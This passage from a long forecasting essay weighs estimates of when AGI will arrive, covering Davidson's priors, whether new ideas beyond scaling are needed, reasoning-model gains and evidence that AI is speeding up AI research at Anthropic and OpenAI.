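For *N* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, this is 363/379, which leaves a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance rises to 8% if each trial is a 1% increase in the total research done so far, and to 15% if each is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. Davidson combined these versions, allowed for the chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

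A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because "first trial" has no clear meaning. Davidson partly answers this by picking the starting chance to match a judgment about a longer period, such as the chance of success in the first century, so the length of a trial hardly matters. But that judgment still depends on whether AGI resembles the achievements he compared it with.

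If AGI needs two independent breakthroughs instead of one, and its chance of arriving in the first 100 years stays the same, the chance by 2036 rises slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4%. The second requirement makes success in the early decades less likely, which moves probability to later years, including the present. The model doesn't assume that both breakthroughs are still missing. A sceptic who expects a late date therefore has to argue that several remain, not just that AGI was always going to need several.

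Since 2021, training compute has grown much faster than Davidson expected. His central assumption was that the largest training run of 2036 would cost $1 billion and that compute would by then be 100 times cheaper than in 2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost $4.6 million, so his assumption implies a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 2036. Nesov estimates that developers could already manage 4 × 10²⁷ in 2026, so nearly all the growth Davidson spread over 16 years happened in six.

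Developers have already used that compute without reaching AGI, so it counts as more failed trials under the framework, and only future growth raises the forecast. Davidson calculated in advance that his 8% would fall to 4.6% if there was still no AGI at the end of 2025.

A larger limitation is that the estimate is made from the standpoint of someone isolated since 1956, so it leaves out what AI can do, including the useful agents and new theorems of the past year. Davidson intended it as a starting point to adjust for such evidence, as he did himself in 2026.

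His objection to Laplace's rule also applies to Alexander's estimate. Alexander's list has three gaps between major advances from the 1950s to 2017, or roughly one advance every 20 years. Someone who knew this in 2017 would have started with a yearly chance of about 1 in 20. After nine years without another advance as important as the LLM, Davidson's formula then gives a median wait of 28 more years, compared with Alexander's nine. The chance of such an advance within five years falls from 36% to 15%.

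Other considerations shorten the expected wait again. Allowing for the growth of research doubled Davidson's own estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036. A comment on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* also questions whether today is a typical moment in the wait. If the number of people who ask when AGI will arrive grows exponentially, half of everyone who ever asks will do so in the last doubling before it arrives. That reasoning would make almost any fashionable technology look imminent, so it deserves little weight. The growth of research deserves more weight and might cancel much of Davidson's correction.

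### From an idea to a working system

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on it. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that time to scaling up, which developers wouldn't have to repeat. If someone found a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could soon give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

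Nesov's figures support this. The largest training run possible in 2026 uses about 200 times as many operations as the largest of 2022. A company could therefore use 1% of that compute to try an untested method, which would still be about twice the compute of the 2022 run.

But compute wasn't the only thing that took time. Developers had to learn how to train large transformers reliably, and they built much of today's software around them. Only some of those tools would carry over to a new method. A new paradigm might also need data that nobody has collected. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord observes that an AI learning to run a café by today's methods would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. A system that learned from experience as efficiently as people do would avoid this problem, but one that still needed a lot of real-world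 practice would take time to get it, however many chips its developer owned.

The rapid spread of RL after the first reasoning models suggests that companies can adopt an idea within two years when it fits what they already have. But they could apply RL to their existing base models, and they would have no such models to start from if they were building a replacement for LLMs.

In October 2025 Bouchard called it extremely unlikely that a new paradigm could get from conception to AGI within seven years. Byrnes replied by imagining how someone in 2018 would have reacted to a prediction about LLMs. At that time, there were only one or two papers on LLMs, and the best AI couldn't pass a science test for 13-year-olds. The prediction would have been that within seven years companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on LLMs, researchers would write 40,000 papers about them, and LLMs would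 pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Almost anyone would have called this absurd, but it happened. Byrnes suggested roughly even odds that the next paradigm takes seven years or less to reach AGI.

Bouchard answered that LLMs still weren't AGI after those seven years. If they do lead to AGI, even people with short timelines must admit that development takes at least nine years, and if they don't, the example shows only that AI can improve a lot in seven years. Bouchard also gave slower examples. About four decades passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, and the first great success of deep learning. LeCun said in 2024 that his plan for human-level AI, published two years earlier, would take at least another decade and probably much more.

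Byrnes is right on the narrow point, because one case of such fast development is enough to make "extremely unlikely" too strong. That case is much weaker evidence for even odds, because he chose LLMs after the fact from many ideas that were obscure in 2018, most of which are still obscure.

They were also timing different things. Byrnes agrees that getting from the first obscure paper to AGI takes much longer than seven years. He expects only the last part, after an approach is about to stop being obscure, to be very short. A forecaster who confuses the two periods will count some years twice. For example, Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, when it began to work well, so a 16-year wait for a comparable approach already includes that approach's years of obscurity. Adding another four decades of development, by analogy with backpropagation, would count those years again.

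The next table combines discovery and development to show the chance of AGI within ten years if AGI needs only one more big idea. The first two rows use Alexander's formula, and the last applies Davidson's correction.

| Idea that AGI needs | 1 year of development | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As important as the LLM | 50% | 44% | 36% | 25% |
| As important as deep learning | 36% | 30% | 24% | 16% |
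| As important as the LLM, with Davidson's correction | 24% | 20% | 15% | 10% |

The usual range for the new-paradigm scenario starts at ten years, so these chances should be close to zero. They are that low only if development alone takes about a decade.

### How sure a sceptic can be

Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 well below 1 in 1,000, and has since given less than 1 in 5,000 before the end of 2034. Bouchard supports these estimates mostly with evidence that scaling won't be enough. One argument cites Ord's calculation that scaling up RL by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Another is that models can't learn from video as they do from text. Even if all of this is right, it shows only that something is missing. Bouchard concedes that researchers could find it soon, but says that it could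 also take them much more than 100 years and that there is no particular reason to expect it soon.

Davidson's formula shows how extreme the 1-in-1,000 forecast is. To get a chance that low for the seven years from 2026 to 2032, after 69 years of failure, the starting annual chance has to be about 1 in 6,900. Someone in 1956 would have had to expect AGI to take nearly 7,000 years. Bouchard could reply that we know much more about AI than anyone did in 1956, but that knowledge is mainly about what LLMs can't do, and we can infer little from it about how hard the missing idea is to find.

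Bouchard has a stronger argument about consistency. Many people moved their AGI forecasts earlier because of progress in LLMs. If they now think AGI will come from an idea nobody has had yet, they should move their forecasts later again, because the success of LLMs is hardly evidence about when someone will have that idea. The best reply is that the LLM boom has also paid for chips, software and researchers that other approaches can use. This justifies keeping some of the change, but probably not all of it.

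Tsvi makes the more careful case for long timelines. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and there is no strong evidence that researchers already have most of them. Tsvi therefore argues that we know little about the date and should spread our probability over many years, with somewhat more on earlier ones. Tsvi gives less than a 4% chance that the companies' current work leads to AGI by 2030.

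When an LLM does something impressive, such as conversing well, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they expected. He thinks they should also conclude that the task takes less general intelligence than they thought. This reasoning is sound, but a sceptic can apply it to anything AI achieves. In 2025 both sides of the debate agreed that models did badly on truly novel problems, and in mathematics that is no longer true. A sceptic could now conclude that proving new theorems takes less general intelligence than people thought. To keep the argument falsifiable, the sceptic would have to name in advance an achievement that would change his mind.

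### The case for broad timelines

Ord reaches a conclusion close to Tsvi's with a different argument. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, he argues that forecasters should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Most of the experts also have wide distributions themselves. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

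Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to 100. His milestone is AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were bad. According to Wiblin, Ord's median hadn't changed by July, though he couldn't rule out such AI within nine months. Ord thinks it could take more than a decade partly because AGI may need further conceptual breakthroughs. If scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, he would take that as a sign that those breakthroughs are needed.

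Ord's forecast looks much like Alexander's waiting-time formula. With a median of 12 years, the formula would give an 80% interval from 16 months to 108 years, so Ord differs mainly in allowing less chance of a very early arrival. Alexander's own forecast is also broad. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs. One of his reasons for later dates is that AI may need continual learning.

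Some of the breadth Ord reports comes from the choice of milestones and the age of the forecasts rather than from uncertainty about AI. A commenter on *Broad timelines* objects that his example milestones differ a lot from one another, and that people could argue for years about whether AI had reached any of them. A vague milestone widens a forecast even for someone who knows exactly how AI will develop. Several of the forecasts he compares date from 2022 and 2023. AI researchers' estimates became about 30% shorter between surveys in those two years, so a pool that includes old forecasts will be too wide and too late. His own figures predate METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

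His recommendation still suits anyone who is unsure whether AGI needs a new paradigm. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that present methods suffice, and that if they do, AGI is 90% likely within ten years. If they don't, AGI needs an idea as important as deep learning, followed by three years of development, and is 30% likely within ten years. The overall chance within ten years is then 60%. Of the remaining 40%, 35 points come from the possibility that AGI needs a new idea. Even if AGI is certain within 30 years when present methods suffice, this forecaster should still think there is about a 19% chance that it takes longer than that.

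## The middle case: scaling plus a few new ideas

The middle scenario falls between scaling present methods unchanged and needing a new idea as important as deep learning. In it, present methods remain the base of AGI, but developers have to add a few new ideas, each of which must improve with more compute or data. For example, a way for models to keep learning after release would count if it worked on existing LLMs and improved with scale. An idea that replaced LLMs would fall outside this scenario because developers would no longer be building on present methods.

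The best-known holder of this view is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs on top of scaling. 80,000 Hours has collected his forecasts. In autumn 2024 he thought AGI might come in "as soon as 10 years". By January 2025 it was "probably 3–5 years away", and in June 2026 he said "We're only a few years out now". His date moved from about 2034 to between 2028 and 2030, then changed little. Nearly all of the move happened in a few months, just as the first reasoning models came out. These models were the kind of new idea he thought AGI might need, which is a good reason to bring the date forward, though he may have had other reasons.

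Hassabis now gives almost the same date as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who bases his forecast on the trend alone. In January 2026 Amodei said that if the exponential trend continued, AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Both men run AI companies and have an incentive to say AGI is close, and 80,000 Hours thinks such executives are too optimistic. Still, Hassabis's date is hardly any later than Amodei's, even though he thinks AGI needs another breakthrough or two. The usual range for the middle scenario, 5 to 15 years, starts at the end of 2031, so he must expect the missing ideas to come soon.

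### What reasoning training added

Reasoning models are the best example of how such an idea arrives. In 2024, many people thought progress from scaling up LLMs was slowing. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, OpenAI had already begun training its base models to reason, using a mix of RL on automatically graded problems and further training on high-quality data. It released a prototype, o1-preview, in September 2024, the full o1 in December and o3 the following April. 80,000 Hours thinks o3 was probably o1 with more RL. The new models also reasoned for longer about each question.

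OpenAI's recently published loss figures help to separate this change from progress in pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL at all. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, set OpenAI's losses beside the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table takes those figures from Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and adds the scores that Epoch AI itself gives:

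| Model | How it differs from GPT-4o | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | | about 0.90 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | Reasoning training | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | More reasoning training | about 0.90 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | Larger pretraining run | about 0.88 | 137 | 137.6 |

The first three losses are nearly equal because OpenAI made o1, and probably o3, from GPT-4o's base model. Comparing these models is therefore close to an experiment in which OpenAI kept the base model and changed only what came after it. The score rose by 22 points on one scale and 18 on the other. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI enlarged the base model without adding reasoning training, and the score rose about half as much. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern with smaller gains. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but score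 130, 133 and 140.

These figures can't show how much of the gain came from the new training and how much from longer thinking, since both changed at once. The ECI also leans towards mathematics and programming, where RL helps most, so the gain on other work was probably smaller.

OpenAI relied on this kind of improvement for a long time. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, hardly differ. Yet GPT-4's ECI score is 126 and GPT-5.2's is 153. Pretraining became a source of rapid progress again only in 2026. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster that year than before.

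The middle scenario also requires new ideas to keep producing gains as developers scale them. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tests this on 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It fits each model's ECI score as a linear function of its base model's loss and its release date. Of two models with the same loss, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (confidence interval 35 to 75%) came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the result holds for the leading companies' closed models. The release date also stands in for everything that improved with time, including thinking time and the quality of training problems. Even so, the gains evidently continued after the first reasoning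 models.

### How much progress sped up

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score at any date grew 90% faster from April 2024, rising by about 15 points a year instead of about 8. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI warns that ECI scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and an error in them would change the size of the ECI speedup.

April 2024 is also five months before o1-preview, which seems to count against crediting reasoning models. But the early date may be a result of the fitting, because a trend line that can bend but can't jump has to start rising before a sudden gain to pass through it.

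In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI used a stricter method. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some point, scored its predictions mainly for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data closely but predicts badly.

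On the first three measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. In Epoch AI's newer figures, the ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually.

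Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests progress didn't speed up because companies haven't aimed their RL at such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed a real change. If its explanation is right, reasoning training sped up progress on the tasks companies trained for, while progress on other tasks continued at the same rate. Since AGI has to cover nearly all cognitive work, reasoning training would then be a smaller step towards it than it appears from the ECI.

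The industry's speedup also began at a single company. nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, about a year apart, and suggested that large-scale RL had reached Anthropic later. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's models improved by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the second rate falls to about 16 if it is measured to Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5. Fable 5 is in the same class as Mythos, which 80,000 Hours describes as well ahead of trend, most likely because of a much larger pretraining run. Some of Anthropic's speedup therefore probably came from pretraining, which weakens nostalgebraist's explanation without ruling it out.

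Rivals copied the first results in much less than a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reproduced many of them by January 2025 with a very simple version of the method and about $1 million of compute for RL. Epoch AI found that o1 held the top ECI score for a little over three months. A secret idea like this gives its discoverer a short lead, though a company may need longer to get the full benefit.

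### A new paradigm, or one more thing to scale

People who expect AGI to need new paradigms can count reasoning as one. Their best evidence is the jump in scores on ARC-AGI-1, an early set of puzzles in François Chollet's ARC series. In December 2024, Chollet said that scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024). Then o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet called this a "step-function increase" and said the GPT models had never shown such an ability to adapt. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, which explains some of the jump but hardly all of it.

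On this reading, a new paradigm arrived without causing a delay, and even saved time. If the best score had kept growing by 6 points a year after September 2024, it would have been about 143 in June 2026. o1 had reached that level by December 2024, so reasoning put the frontier roughly a year and a half ahead of the old trend. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain from reasoning, because companies would have put more money into pretraining without it.

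The other reading is that developers found another input to scale. RL is much older than LLMs, and developers had already used it to train LLMs on human ratings. They had lacked a base model reliable enough to reach some right answers, and larger pretraining runs produced one. Pachocki's view that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence from pretraining fits this account. So does how quickly DeepSeek imitated the method, since a method that works in its simplest form can't have depended on a rare insight.

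The second reading better explains why reasoning models appeared when they did. If it is right, other known ideas may also need stronger base models before they work, and when that happens depends partly on compute, which is easier to forecast than inspiration. The first reading better explains the results on ARC-AGI-1, which had barely improved through four years of larger models. On both readings, developers did not delay. But this is one case, and people discuss it because it worked; if reasoning training had failed until 2027, the same forecasters would be arguing about why scaling had stalled.

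### How long a few more ideas might take

Suppose AGI needs two more ideas, and the field produces one every three years on average, at random. "At random" means that the chance of an idea in the next month is always the same, however long the field has waited. This differs from the waiting-time formula that Scott Alexander uses, in which a long wait so far implies a long wait to come. If *k* is the number of ideas needed, *m* is the average gap between them and *x* = *t*/*m*, the chance of having them all within *t* years is

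P(wait ≤ *t*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!)

The sum in brackets has one term for each idea. For two ideas it is just 1 + *x*, and with a gap of three years the result reaches 50% at about five years. Other numbers of ideas give these waits:

| Ideas needed | 10% chance within | Median wait | 90% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 years | 2.1 years | 6.9 years | 81% |
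| 2 | 1.6 years | 5.0 years | 11.7 years | 50% |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 8.0 years | 16.0 years | 23% |
| 4 | 5.2 years | 11.0 years | 20.0 years | 9% |

Each additional missing idea adds about three years to the median AGI timeline. Hassabis's "one or two" missing ideas therefore imply a median of two to five years, and his "few years" would be easier to defend if only one were missing.

The average gap between new ideas matters just as much, and it is a guess. 80,000 Hours says that new drivers of progress have come along every couple of years. With an average gap of two years, the median wait for two ideas falls to 3.4 years. If ideas arrive every three years but AGI needs only half of them, the useful ones come every six years on average, and the median wait for two is ten years.

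Researchers could also look for both ideas at once. If separate teams pursue them, and each idea takes three years on average, the median wait for both is 3.7 years instead of 5.0. But if nobody can see that the second idea is needed until the first one works, the searches have to happen one after the other.

Developers also need time to scale the last idea. About 14 months passed between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5, which made coding agents widely useful. Allowing two years for this step moves the median for two ideas to about seven years, or the end of 2033. The usual range for the middle scenario, 5 to 15 years, then contains about two thirds of the probability, so it is reasonable on these assumptions. About 26% of the probability falls within the first five years.

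Some of the wait for new ideas may not delay AGI, because companies keep scaling while researchers search. If AGI needs another four years of growth in effective compute anyway, an idea that turns up in the third year causes little delay. The chance that one idea arrives within those four years is 74%, and the chance that two do is 38%. This is the most natural explanation for how Hassabis and Amodei can agree on when AGI will arrive despite their different views on how to reach it.

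### Whether this is a scenario of its own

"Scaling" has always included new ideas. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year, twice the efficiency gain that 80,000 Hours assumes. For example, Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Vladimir Nesov put the largest training run of 2022 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so these models used less than five times as much compute. Compute for experiments helped Anthropic find its better methods, but larger training runs can explain only a small part of the improvement since 2022.

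If that is typical, developers have done almost no pure scaling (enlarging a fixed recipe) since 2022. Most people who say that scaling is enough must then mean that it is enough if new ideas keep arriving at their usual rate, so their forecasts describe the middle scenario.

The two scenarios differ if AGI requires some new idea, rather than just arriving sooner with it. In the scaling scenario, a missing idea slows progress, but enough compute makes up for it. In the middle scenario, models lack some ability at any affordable scale until someone finds the idea. Reasoning models provide evidence of both patterns. On the ECI, scores kept improving with GPT-4.5, which did not use reasoning, so reasoning looks like a way to speed up progress. On ARC-AGI-1, larger models had made almost no progress before reasoning was introduced, so it looks more like a requirement.

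Growth in the ECI and in time horizons already reflects human ratings, reasoning and many smaller inventions. A forecaster who extends those trends and then adds five years for two more ideas of the same sort counts those ideas twice. Adding time makes sense only for an idea that the trend has never depended on. Continual learning could be one, since developers built the first useful coding agents without it.

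## What happens to timelines when AI does AI research

Estimates of how long it will take to find a missing idea are mostly based on how quickly people have found such ideas before, so they stop applying if AI takes over part of the search. Even if LLMs can never become AGI, they might become good enough at AI research to find the paradigm that replaces them, in which case scaling LLMs would be the fastest route to AGI.

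Suppose AGI needs an idea as important as deep learning, and human researchers would take another 16 years to find it, which is the median wait under Scott Alexander's rule. They would find it at the end of 2042. But if AI makes the search five times as fast from the end of 2028, the remaining 14 years of work take less than three, and the idea arrives in autumn 2031. If AI only doubles the speed, the idea arrives at the end of 2035. A sceptic who is right that AGI needs a new paradigm could still predict it a decade too late.

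### The feedback loop

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the work AI would have to take over. Researchers choose an idea, design an experiment to test it, run the experiment and analyse the results, which suggest the next idea. AI has gone furthest with designing experiments, where much of the work is writing and debugging code. It also helps with analysis by drawing charts and looking for patterns across runs. There is much less data on how well it chooses ideas.

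When AI does AI research, the improvements it helps find go into the next model, which is better at finding more. A company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, day and night. But the company has to train a new model to get the full benefit of a new algorithm, so each round of improvement takes time.

When AI does AI research, each improvement speeds up the research but also uses up the easiest discoveries. Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose also that each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, but the better models double the speed of research. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.5 / 2, or 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much work, the first three take 12, 15 and nearly 19 months, and progress slows.

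Experiments also need chips. If better models double the speed at which researchers work but the company has no more chips for experiments, discoveries might come only 1.41 (√2) times as fast. Progress in the first example then slows too, with the second doubling taking 12.7 months and the third 13.5. The same models, with the same diminishing returns, can therefore produce either a runaway acceleration or a slowdown, depending on how much research relies on computing power.

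### Waiting for experiments

A researcher on a 100-day project might spend 50 days writing code and analysing results and 50 days waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast but doesn't shorten the wait, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the coding and analysis instantly, the project would still take 50 days, so research could be at most twice as fast.

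This example assumes that extra thought can't save any waiting. In practice, a researcher with more time can catch mistakes before starting a run, test an idea on a smaller model, or choose a more informative experiment. Economists use a formula that allows for this:

speed of progress = (½ × *L*^ρ + ½ × *C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *L* is research labour and *C* is computing power for experiments, both relative to today, and ρ is how easily one can replace the other. With ρ = −1, the formula matches the 100-day project. As ρ approaches 0, it becomes √(*L* × *C*), which has no ceiling. The table shows how fast progress would be if labour sped up and computing power stayed the same:

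| Speed of research labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.3 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 6.8 | 32 |
| Without limit | 2.0 | 10 | no limit |

People disagree about whether full automation would double the speed of progress or multiply it by ten or more, in large part because they disagree about ρ. Ege Erdil, who stresses the shortage of computing power for experiments, is nearer the left of the table, and Forethought is nearer the right. It's hard to estimate ρ from past data because AI companies have added researchers and chips at the same time. A better test is a company where AI has sped up researchers' work by much more than the supply of chips has grown.

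### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic may now be such a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's research between August 12 and October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free for the analysis. Mowshowitz notes that the team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

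The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the 1.9 estimate too high, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would not affect the estimate.

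A one-off jump is harder to rule out as part of the explanation. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores also fit a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The figure is 1.69 if the faster growth starts ten weeks later. This matters for forecasts because a one-off gain doesn't repeat every year. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The error bars are wide enough to allow all of these readings.

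*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and a smaller share of the acceleration in late 2025. Hiring may be another cause, since two of the eleven researchers METR quotes named it as a main factor. But Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. The company told METR that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore judge from the scores whether progress sped up, but they have to trust METR that AI was the cause, and the feedback loop depends on AI being the cause. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, and Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

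Anthropic's public report in August was more modest, saying that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, the central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Companies have reasons to shade such figures upward to impress investors or downward to postpone safety obligations.

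### What the companies count

Wiblin reports that Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026. In the second quarter of that year, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates from this eightfold increase that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, half of the increase disappears. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. Wiblin adds that coding takes up less and less of the staff's time as AI automates it, so the speed of research increasingly depends on its other, messier parts.

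Surveys tend to give high estimates of how much AI speeds up work. Respondents to METR's AI usage survey in May reported a median speedup of three times, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) expects speed to overstate value. Someone who uses AI to produce ten charts in the time of one has not necessarily learned ten times as much. METR (2026) also gave little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, because of its sample size and framing, and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

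Trials with programmers have the opposite problem. METR (2026) explains that keen users of AI were less willing to take part in its trials, and that those who did take part held back tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made them less willing to work without AI.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt explains that if AI makes staff four times as productive, the company should be equally well off if it lost all its AI assistance but each employee could do four hours of work in every hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had achieved such a gain. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year,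 well below METR's later estimate.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as its counts of code and experiments, and people still choose its research priorities.

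In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) compared the company's spending on agents and its researchers' use of time with its output of code, experiments and ECI points. It describes the agents' performance as still uneven. The ECI is the most important of these measures for the feedback loop, because a company can write more code and run more experiments without building better models any sooner. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI doubled in 2024 and has been steady since, then heavy use of coding agents hasn't yet produced a second acceleration in that progress. That is the best public reason to doubt that AI explains most of Anthropic's speedup. But OpenAI may be a few months behind Anthropic, and its agents may have kept progress from slowing down.

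### Choosing the right experiment

AI could get more research out of limited computing power by wasting less of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments, using eight AI research problems that include choosing data for pretraining and defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on a single chip and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of computing or five days have passed. Because every model uses the same coding agent, differences in programming skill have little effect on the outcome.

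Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on each problem before attempting it. At least two experts attempted each problem with the same coder, and the best attempt became the standard. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

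In the example of the 100-day project, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut the 50 days of waiting to about 22. With the other half sped up tenfold, the project would take 27 days, making research 3.7 times as fast instead of 1.8. But although models now reach an expert's result much sooner, their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

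The eight problems were also easy to check and gave quick feedback, and someone else had already chosen them. Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing the problem as part of research taste, but they didn't test it. A real frontier experiment may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so a researcher gets far fewer chances to learn from mistakes. If the result did carry over, it would matter a great deal for timelines, because when Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

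### Twice as fast, or ten times

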